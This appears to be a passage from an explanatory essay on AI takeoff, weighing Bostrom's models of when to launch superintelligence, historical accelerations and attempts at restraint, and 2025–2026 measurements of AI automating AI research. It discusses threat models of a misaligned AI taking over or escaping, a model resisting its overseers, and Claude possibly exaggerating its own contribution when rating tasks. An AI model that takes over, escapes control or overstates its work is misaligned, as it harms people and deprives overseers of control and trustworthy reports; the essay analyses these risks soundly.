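Advanced AI might remove most of these limits on human rulers too. It could guard a ruler day and night, and perhaps find a way to stop ageing. One commenter suggested that an all-powerful ruler might replace other people with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. Hitler spared some groups partly because he needed their help, but a ruler with enough machines would not need help from other people.

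Still, few human rulers would want everyone dead, whereas an AI with unrelated goals might kill people because they were in the way. Survivors of a tyranny would have some chance of a better government later. This is a strong reason to prefer a human takeover, although it weakens if the ruler can use AI to make the regime permanent. It also assumes that life under the regime would be better than extinction, and some of the commenters feared a sadistic ruler more.

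Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have absorbed a good deal of human morality, and Davidson could be right. If it is hard, the AI's goals would be close to arbitrary, and the human would be the safer choice. The answer also depends on which human takes over, since a criminal group that steals an obedient superintelligence could be much worse than an elected leader who abuses emergency powers. One commenter concluded that companies should guard their models more closely against theft, which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape.

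## Calculations of how long to wait

Delaying superintelligence may make it safer, but people who could have lived to benefit from it will die in the meantime. A few writers have tried to calculate how long a delay would be justified despite these deaths. Their answers range from no delay to many decades, depending mostly on whose lives they count and how quickly they expect safety research to reduce the danger.

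### Bostrom's simplest model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and counts only people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model offers two choices: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

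(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he told a critic on the forum LessWrong that reading the model this way would risk being highly misleading. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, as well as the option of launching later. It also assumes that a person's thousandth year is as valuable as their fiftieth.

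### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent today and a year of safety research would lower it to 8 percent. Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion people alive. If a successful launch would have given each of those people a very long life, waiting a year loses 0.75 percent of the benefit. The launch has a 92 percent chance of success after the wait, so the expected loss is about 0.7 percentage points. The risk falls by 2 points, which is more than the loss, so it is better to wait. If another year would lower the risk only from 8 to 7.5 percent, it would be better to launch.

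In general, another year is worth waiting for when

p<sub>now</sub> − p<sub>next</sub> > L × (1 − p<sub>next</sub>)

Here p is the risk of catastrophe and L is the share of the benefit that people lose in a year. The rule leaves out the value of the year they live while waiting, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years.

Bostrom's own timing model works in a similar way but uses a much higher death rate. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, which has to be 2.5 percent for people to live another 40 years on average. In reality most people die old, so the present death rate is less than a third of his. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the rule favours waiting until the risk falls to about 20 percent at Bostrom's death rate, but to about 7 percent at the present one. The gap would narrow over a wait of decades, because the people now alive would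 grow older and die at a higher rate. For a delay of a few years, though, his model predicts about three times as many deaths during the wait as would actually occur.

Even with the higher death rate, waiting is often best in his model. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, he finds that launching immediately is best, because too many people would die before the risk fell much.

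### Discounting, quality of life and extra years

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in steps, first by assuming that people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The possible gain shrinks much more than what people stand to lose, so waiting becomes more attractive.

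He next assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. This effect has a limit, because people who expect a much better life also have a strong reason to wait until the launch is more likely to succeed. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

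Finally, he accounts for the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He uses a formula from studies of how patients value longer lives, in which doubling someone's years makes those years only about 1.67 times as valuable.

The table adds these assumptions in order. The second column, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The other columns give the best delay for three starting risks if a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year.

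| Assumption added | Launch now or never: highest risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

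The 97 percent figure is therefore fragile, since a discount rate economists would consider ordinary cuts it by more than half. The delays change less, but launching after the best delay can still be very dangerous. With all three assumptions and a starting risk of 50 percent, people would wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### Priority for the worse off

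The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not live through a ten-year delay that a healthy teenager would probably survive, and someone in misery has less to lose from a risky launch. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, it should favour an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so a delay may not be any easier for them.

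An opposing view is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, the old have little to gain from launching superintelligence and the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem to be worth little mainly because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

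The study shows that very old people value their lives. It fits less well with his claim that people in poor health should accept a greater risk of death for a chance of something better, because these patients would give up very little of their remaining time in exchange for good health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the dangerous system itself and use it in their work. In his examples, research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, whereas five years of work before AGI, at 5 percent a year, would reduce it by only 23 percent.

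If AGI is five years away and the risk is 50 percent today, the best plan at these rates is to pause for about 16 months once AGI exists. If people could also speed up its arrival, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. At a starting risk of 80 percent, speeding up its arrival would no longer help.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly, then slowing down before deploying it widely. This advice resembles Altman's preference for an early start and a slow takeoff, because a pause at that point lengthens the takeoff.

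The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, but nobody has measured how fast such research would go. It also assumes that developers can keep a powerful system in the laboratory for over a year and stop it from improving itself while they examine it. If they can't, they will have rushed to build a dangerous system without getting the pause that was supposed to justify rushing.

Bostrom also models a pause that includes safety tests, with riskier systems more likely to fail them. In one example, launching only after good enough results doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, using the results to decide when to launch shortens the wait by two years but adds 1.5 percentage points of risk. Both approaches do better than fixing the launch date in advance, provided that whoever is in charge would delay the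 launch after a bad result.

### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody can simply choose the date, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to delay AI could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If the pause exempts national security, AI research could move into military projects with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Worldwide enforcement might require a powerful system of control, which could outlast its purpose. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

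He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a company acting alone could rarely pause for the 16 months his examples favour without losing its lead. A longer pause would need cooperation. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

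### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economist Charles Jones, whose model of research underlies most work on self-improving AI, studied a related trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. A planner chooses when to switch it off so as to maximise total welfare. The best time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

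A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that both the growth and the risk stop when the planner turns it off. Suppose also that people value a year of life today at six times their yearly income.

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the planner should run AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33 percent. If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, getting richer justifies less risk to people who are already comfortable, so the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and a total risk of about 4 percent.

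The planner should accept much more risk if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does. For example, if AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, and each year counted equally, people now alive would gain on average at any extinction risk below 50 percent, however quickly extra income loses value. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on the wealth it creates.

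### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter much less than whether humanity survives, as Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste". He left this view out of his 2026 calculations, but he describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other threats humanity faces while it waits.

The trade-off has the same form as before, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of the death rate. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the best time to launch is after roughly 38 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. If that chance is 0.5 percent, the best time is after about 23 years, when the launch risk is 4.5 percent. With the same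 starting risk and rate of decline, Bostrom's simplest timing model gives a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19 percent.

Even partly adopting the impersonal view changes the answer. One commenter on LessWrong suggested asking what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6 percent. The extra years would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive fairly little and make humanity much safer.

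### Objections and Bostrom's answers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out things most people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that replying that people are confused about their own interests would be a kind of paternalism.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may prefer an earlier one to save their parents. These preferences might roughly cancel out, but nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. He agreed that this wish belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he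 had planned but said he might never complete.

One critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about distant generations. The critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a sound moral outlook, so it is worth knowing what it implies.

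Another LessWrong commenter compared a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The simplest model treats these as equal. Almost everyone would call the second monstrous, but for anyone who cares about the future, the first is worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction is fair, but it does not justify ignoring the difference between a disaster with survivors and one without.

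Superintelligence might also fail to extend life for most people, either because it couldn't stop ageing or because its owners kept the treatment for themselves. If the average person had only a 10 percent chance of living another 1,400 years after a successful launch, and otherwise had 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be about 25 percent. Ordinary doubts about medicine therefore weaken the argument less than one might expect. A worse problem is that the model has no outcome worse than death, although some people who survived a launch might live in permanent servitude or misery.

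Medicine might also stop ageing without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom accepts this, writing that if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 percent, a delay of 50 years would harm people no more than a delay of ten years does now. Some commenters complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

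Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives. On LessWrong, a commenter objected that the surgery comparison leaves the patient no say in the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the decision, and that his calculations likewise do not settle who should decide about AI. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company the right to act on the result without asking anyone else.

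## The record of earlier accelerations and of attempts to restrain technology

Both sides in the debate over takeoff appeal to history. World economic growth has sped up sharply before, and people have sometimes tried to hold back inventions that frightened them. Population and growth figures are evidence on whether another acceleration is plausible. Britain's industrialisation and the early decades of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are better evidence on how people would fare in one and whether they could control it.

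### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois announced in the journal *Science* that the human population was on course to become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. For *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to a curve:

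population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)<sup>0.99</sup>

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years remaining before the predicted date halves. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7 percent. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

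Their explanation was that people cooperate. A larger human population can organise itself better against hunger and disease, so it grows faster, whereas crowded fruit flies compete for food and their numbers level off. Any equation in which the growth rate rises with population in this way reaches infinity on some date, so the data could only determine which date.

The curve fit world population well for about thirty years. According to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. It gives 5.1 billion people for mid-1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, but 54 billion for mid-2023, when there were about 8 billion.

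Writers disagree about when the population departed from the curve. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure to 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) to the late 1970s, and International Business Times UK to about 1993. The table compares the curve with population figures collected by the economist Michael Kremer, and its growth rates explain most of the disagreement.

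| Decade | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and fell below the curve's rate around the late 1970s. But the population itself had been above the curve, so it did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster had misunderstood the source of population growth. The population was growing mainly because more children were surviving, not because people were having many more of them, and death rates can fall only so far. Parents who expect their children to live also tend to have fewer, and education, paid work and contraception gave women more say in how many children they had. The mathematical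 biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

Later curves may not last either. Yakovenko (2025) refitted the steep curve to data up to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and found that it describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. The paper predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations'.

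Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted society to build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to roughly halve the birth rate. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly because families chose to have fewer children. Some governments used force, as in India's sterilisation campaigns of the 1970s and China's one-child policy. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises an article by the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who treats the episode as a warning about present-day forecasts of catastrophe because policies meant to save the planet did serious harm. That harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence before coercing anyone, but it doesn't show that later warnings are wrong.

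### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Kremer explained both the long acceleration and its end. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. He then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology soon led to more people instead of richer ones. Together these give

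growth rate of population = a constant × population

Between 1500 and 1960, the population in his data grew about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold, which is close to what the equation predicts. The match is worse from 5000 BC to 1500, when the population grew 85-fold but its growth rate only about sevenfold, and the early figures are rough guesses.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. A larger region could support more people, so it should have produced more inventions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and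 in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, and Kremer's equation predicts only about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and the feedback between population and technology weakens. This change was hard to detect even afterwards. Kremer had data up to 1990, but he still found little evidence of a break at 1970 in his preferred statistical test.

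The loop weakened because greater wealth stopped leading to more people. AI could restore that link, since profits can pay for more automated researchers. AI Impacts similarly argues in *Historical economic growth trends* that limits set by human biology might not apply if machines could replace human labour. The end of the population explosion is therefore weak evidence that an AI-driven acceleration would also stop early.

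### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) modeled estimated world output over two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
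| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's fit had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004.

His extrapolations have been less accurate than his fit to past growth. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The world economy is also nowhere near doubling every six years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the history of world output, puts the shortest doubling at 15 years, ending in 1975, and the later ones at 20 years or more. With so few past transitions, Hanson had almost no data for estimating the next one, and in the abstract of a later version he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests"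 a new mode within a century.

Whether growth accelerates smoothly or in steps may matter less than it seems. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the economist David Roodman accepted that growth might accelerate in episodes. But he pointed out that if each episode is a hundred times faster than the last, the one after Hanson's next mode could arrive within days and bring doublings in seconds. Garfinkel rejected the hypothesis that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Roodman answered that a weaker relationship still leads to infinity, and estimated one for the period since 10,000 BC. However, his own model underestimated the industrial revolution, giving only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He also said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to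 verbal argument.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in recent statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) starts from the idea that computers and software can cause runaway growth only if they substitute easily for other things. Consumers would have to spend a growing share of their money on information products as these got cheaper, or firms would have to replace workers with machines so readily that most income went to the owners of capital. Growth in productivity and the capital stock should then accelerate.

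Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests, which relied mainly on American data, came out negative. Productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in all capital were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century or more away if these trends continued.

His data end before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the systems that now worry people. The tests would also take much longer to detect an explosion confined to a few AI laboratories than one that spread through the whole economy. Repeating them every year would take little effort, and a sharp rise in capital's share of income would be a useful warning for workers even if no explosion followed.

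### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the range of guns and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

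The first nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps. They raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as several thousand years of progress at the old rate would have. But the bombs were so expensive that AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Whether the bomb counts as a leap therefore depends on the measure, which complicates Yudkowsky's use of Hiroshima as a case with no useful weaker version.

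The researchers found ten large jumps across 37 trends, but the rate for technology in general must be lower, because they deliberately looked at technologies where people suspected a jump. Several of the ten were single projects, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*, whose builders chose to make a ship much bigger than earlier ones. The study is good evidence against the claim that progress is always smooth, but poor evidence about how a self-improving system would behave, because none of these technologies designed its own successor.

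### Who gained from British industrialisation

An acceleration can transform the world without making ordinary people better off. Economies grew in the farming era, but most people remained poor. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology led to denser populations but not significantly richer ones.

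Britain's industrial revolution eventually broke this pattern, but wages lagged behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' Pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. A weaver who started work in 1780 would have died before most of the gains arrived. Handloom weavers did especially badly, losing their trade to power looms and seeing their weekly earnings fall by more than half.

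Historians have argued about these figures for generations. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein used different prices, allowed for unemployment, and found that a typical working-class family gained less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's later estimates were more optimistic than Feinstein's. The results depend heavily on what workers paid for food and rent, which the surviving records cover unevenly. Evidence other than wage records mostly supports the pessimists. Men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before them, and life expectancy in the big industrial cities seems to have dropped below 30 in the 1830s.

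The cause of the delay matters more for AI than its exact length. Allen thinks the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits grew first, and wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of their profits. Others put more weight on the wars with France, expensive food and a rapidly growing population. If Allen is right, faster investment might shorten the delay. But political changes also helped workers later, including trade unions, public health laws and the vote, which many urban working men got only in 1867. If reforms like these still take decades, a fast takeoff would produce far more wealth and upheaval before they arrived.

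Output per worker in Britain grew by only about 0.6 percent a year during the pause in wage growth, so the case does not show that speed hurts workers. Two generations gained little even though the transition was very slow. Wages recovered because factories needed people. If AI could do almost any job, wages might never recover, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They found that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than nitrogen fusion could supply it. They still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory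 experimental support.

The physicists had a precise question, a well-tested theory for answering it, and a clear deadline. AI developers have none of these. No theory lets them calculate whether a new model will resist its overseers, and they may not know which model is the first that could. They do share the secrecy of the bomb project, in which a small group decided on behalf of everyone on Earth that the risk was acceptable.

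Their calculation was right, but another from the same weapons programme was badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout sickened people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

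The atmosphere case is also weak evidence about restraint, because the answer was reassuring and nobody had to stop. The project's momentum is better evidence. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany had no bomb programme close to success, which removed the original reason for hurrying, yet Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience.

### The Asilomar conference

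In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that set safety precautions according to each experiment's estimated danger. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

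The American government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the original letter, came to think the alarm had been foolish. Even so, the pause had lasted only seven months and done little harm.

Asilomar worked partly because few people could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants that a government could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. AI research also depends on a fairly small number of experts, but the leading developers are companies with investors and rivals, and each could lose a great deal by waiting. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria to make an escape less dangerous, while weakening an AI system removes much of its commercial value.

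### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons are a closer match in one respect, because rivals who distrusted each other still agreed on limits, though slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000, and has since fallen to around 12,000.

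Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have still had impressive results. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The achievement is fragile, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

Nuclear inspectors had physical things to look for. Making bomb material requires large plants, tests shake the ground, and satellites can count missile silos. Data centres and the few factories that can make the best chips are a partial equivalent for advanced AI. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and nobody can detect a training run from another continent the way they can detect a nuclear explosion. Stored bombs also earn nothing, whereas governments that restrict AI must give up medicines, profits and perhaps military advantages.

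The timetable is the best historical argument that a fast takeoff would be worse. Leaders negotiated after seeing two cities ruined and coming close to a war, and they had decades to fail and try again. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, the whole process would have to fit into those months, or governments would have to agree in advance about a danger they had not yet seen.

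### How much a few cases can prove

Other examples would suggest different lessons, and a writer who begins with the ozone layer will probably end up more hopeful about AI than one who begins with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded, partly because manufacturers could sell substitutes.

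Asilomar shows that scientists do sometimes stop promising research, and the Soviet programme shows that signing a treaty may mean nothing without inspections. Such cases can disprove general claims, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that people would restrain AI, because there are too few of them and they differ in too many ways to tell which differences matter. The sample is also biased towards survival, because no historian would be left to record a failure of restraint that ended civilisation.

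## Measurements and incidents inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

AI companies offer more direct evidence than history does, because their staff can see whether AI is speeding up its own development and whether people can still supervise it. But the companies choose what to measure and publish. No one has yet observed a fast takeoff, but in November 2026 outside evaluators concluded that one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

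### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

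In September Anthropic published a broader measure of AI involvement in research tasks, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in this sense in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI did large parts of the task under close direction or played a larger role, but none of the work reached level 5.

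According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, which it sorted into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to exaggerate what AI contributed, the 26 percent figure is too high. Outsiders could check this by rating a sample of the tasks themselves if they had access to the records.

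Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of how fast research is going. If all tasks had taken equally long and AI now finished 26 percent of them instantly, with nothing else changed, research would go about 35 percent faster. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. They had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged AI researcher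 by March 2028.

AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude is asked to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training.

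To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, in which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

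Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. An earlier automated system had written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but the researchers who judged the work knew the questions well and had no reason to favor the AI.

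### Whether AI progress is speeding up

In a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. The company did not conclude that its overall progress had doubled, which it estimated would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold figure and that estimate. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and thinks that a 40-fold gain would have a much larger effect.

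METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey. In a review published in May, it said the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic asked the questions. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

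Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all their evidence, they estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

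According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress would have sped up by only about 20 percent without AI's help. METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute faster.

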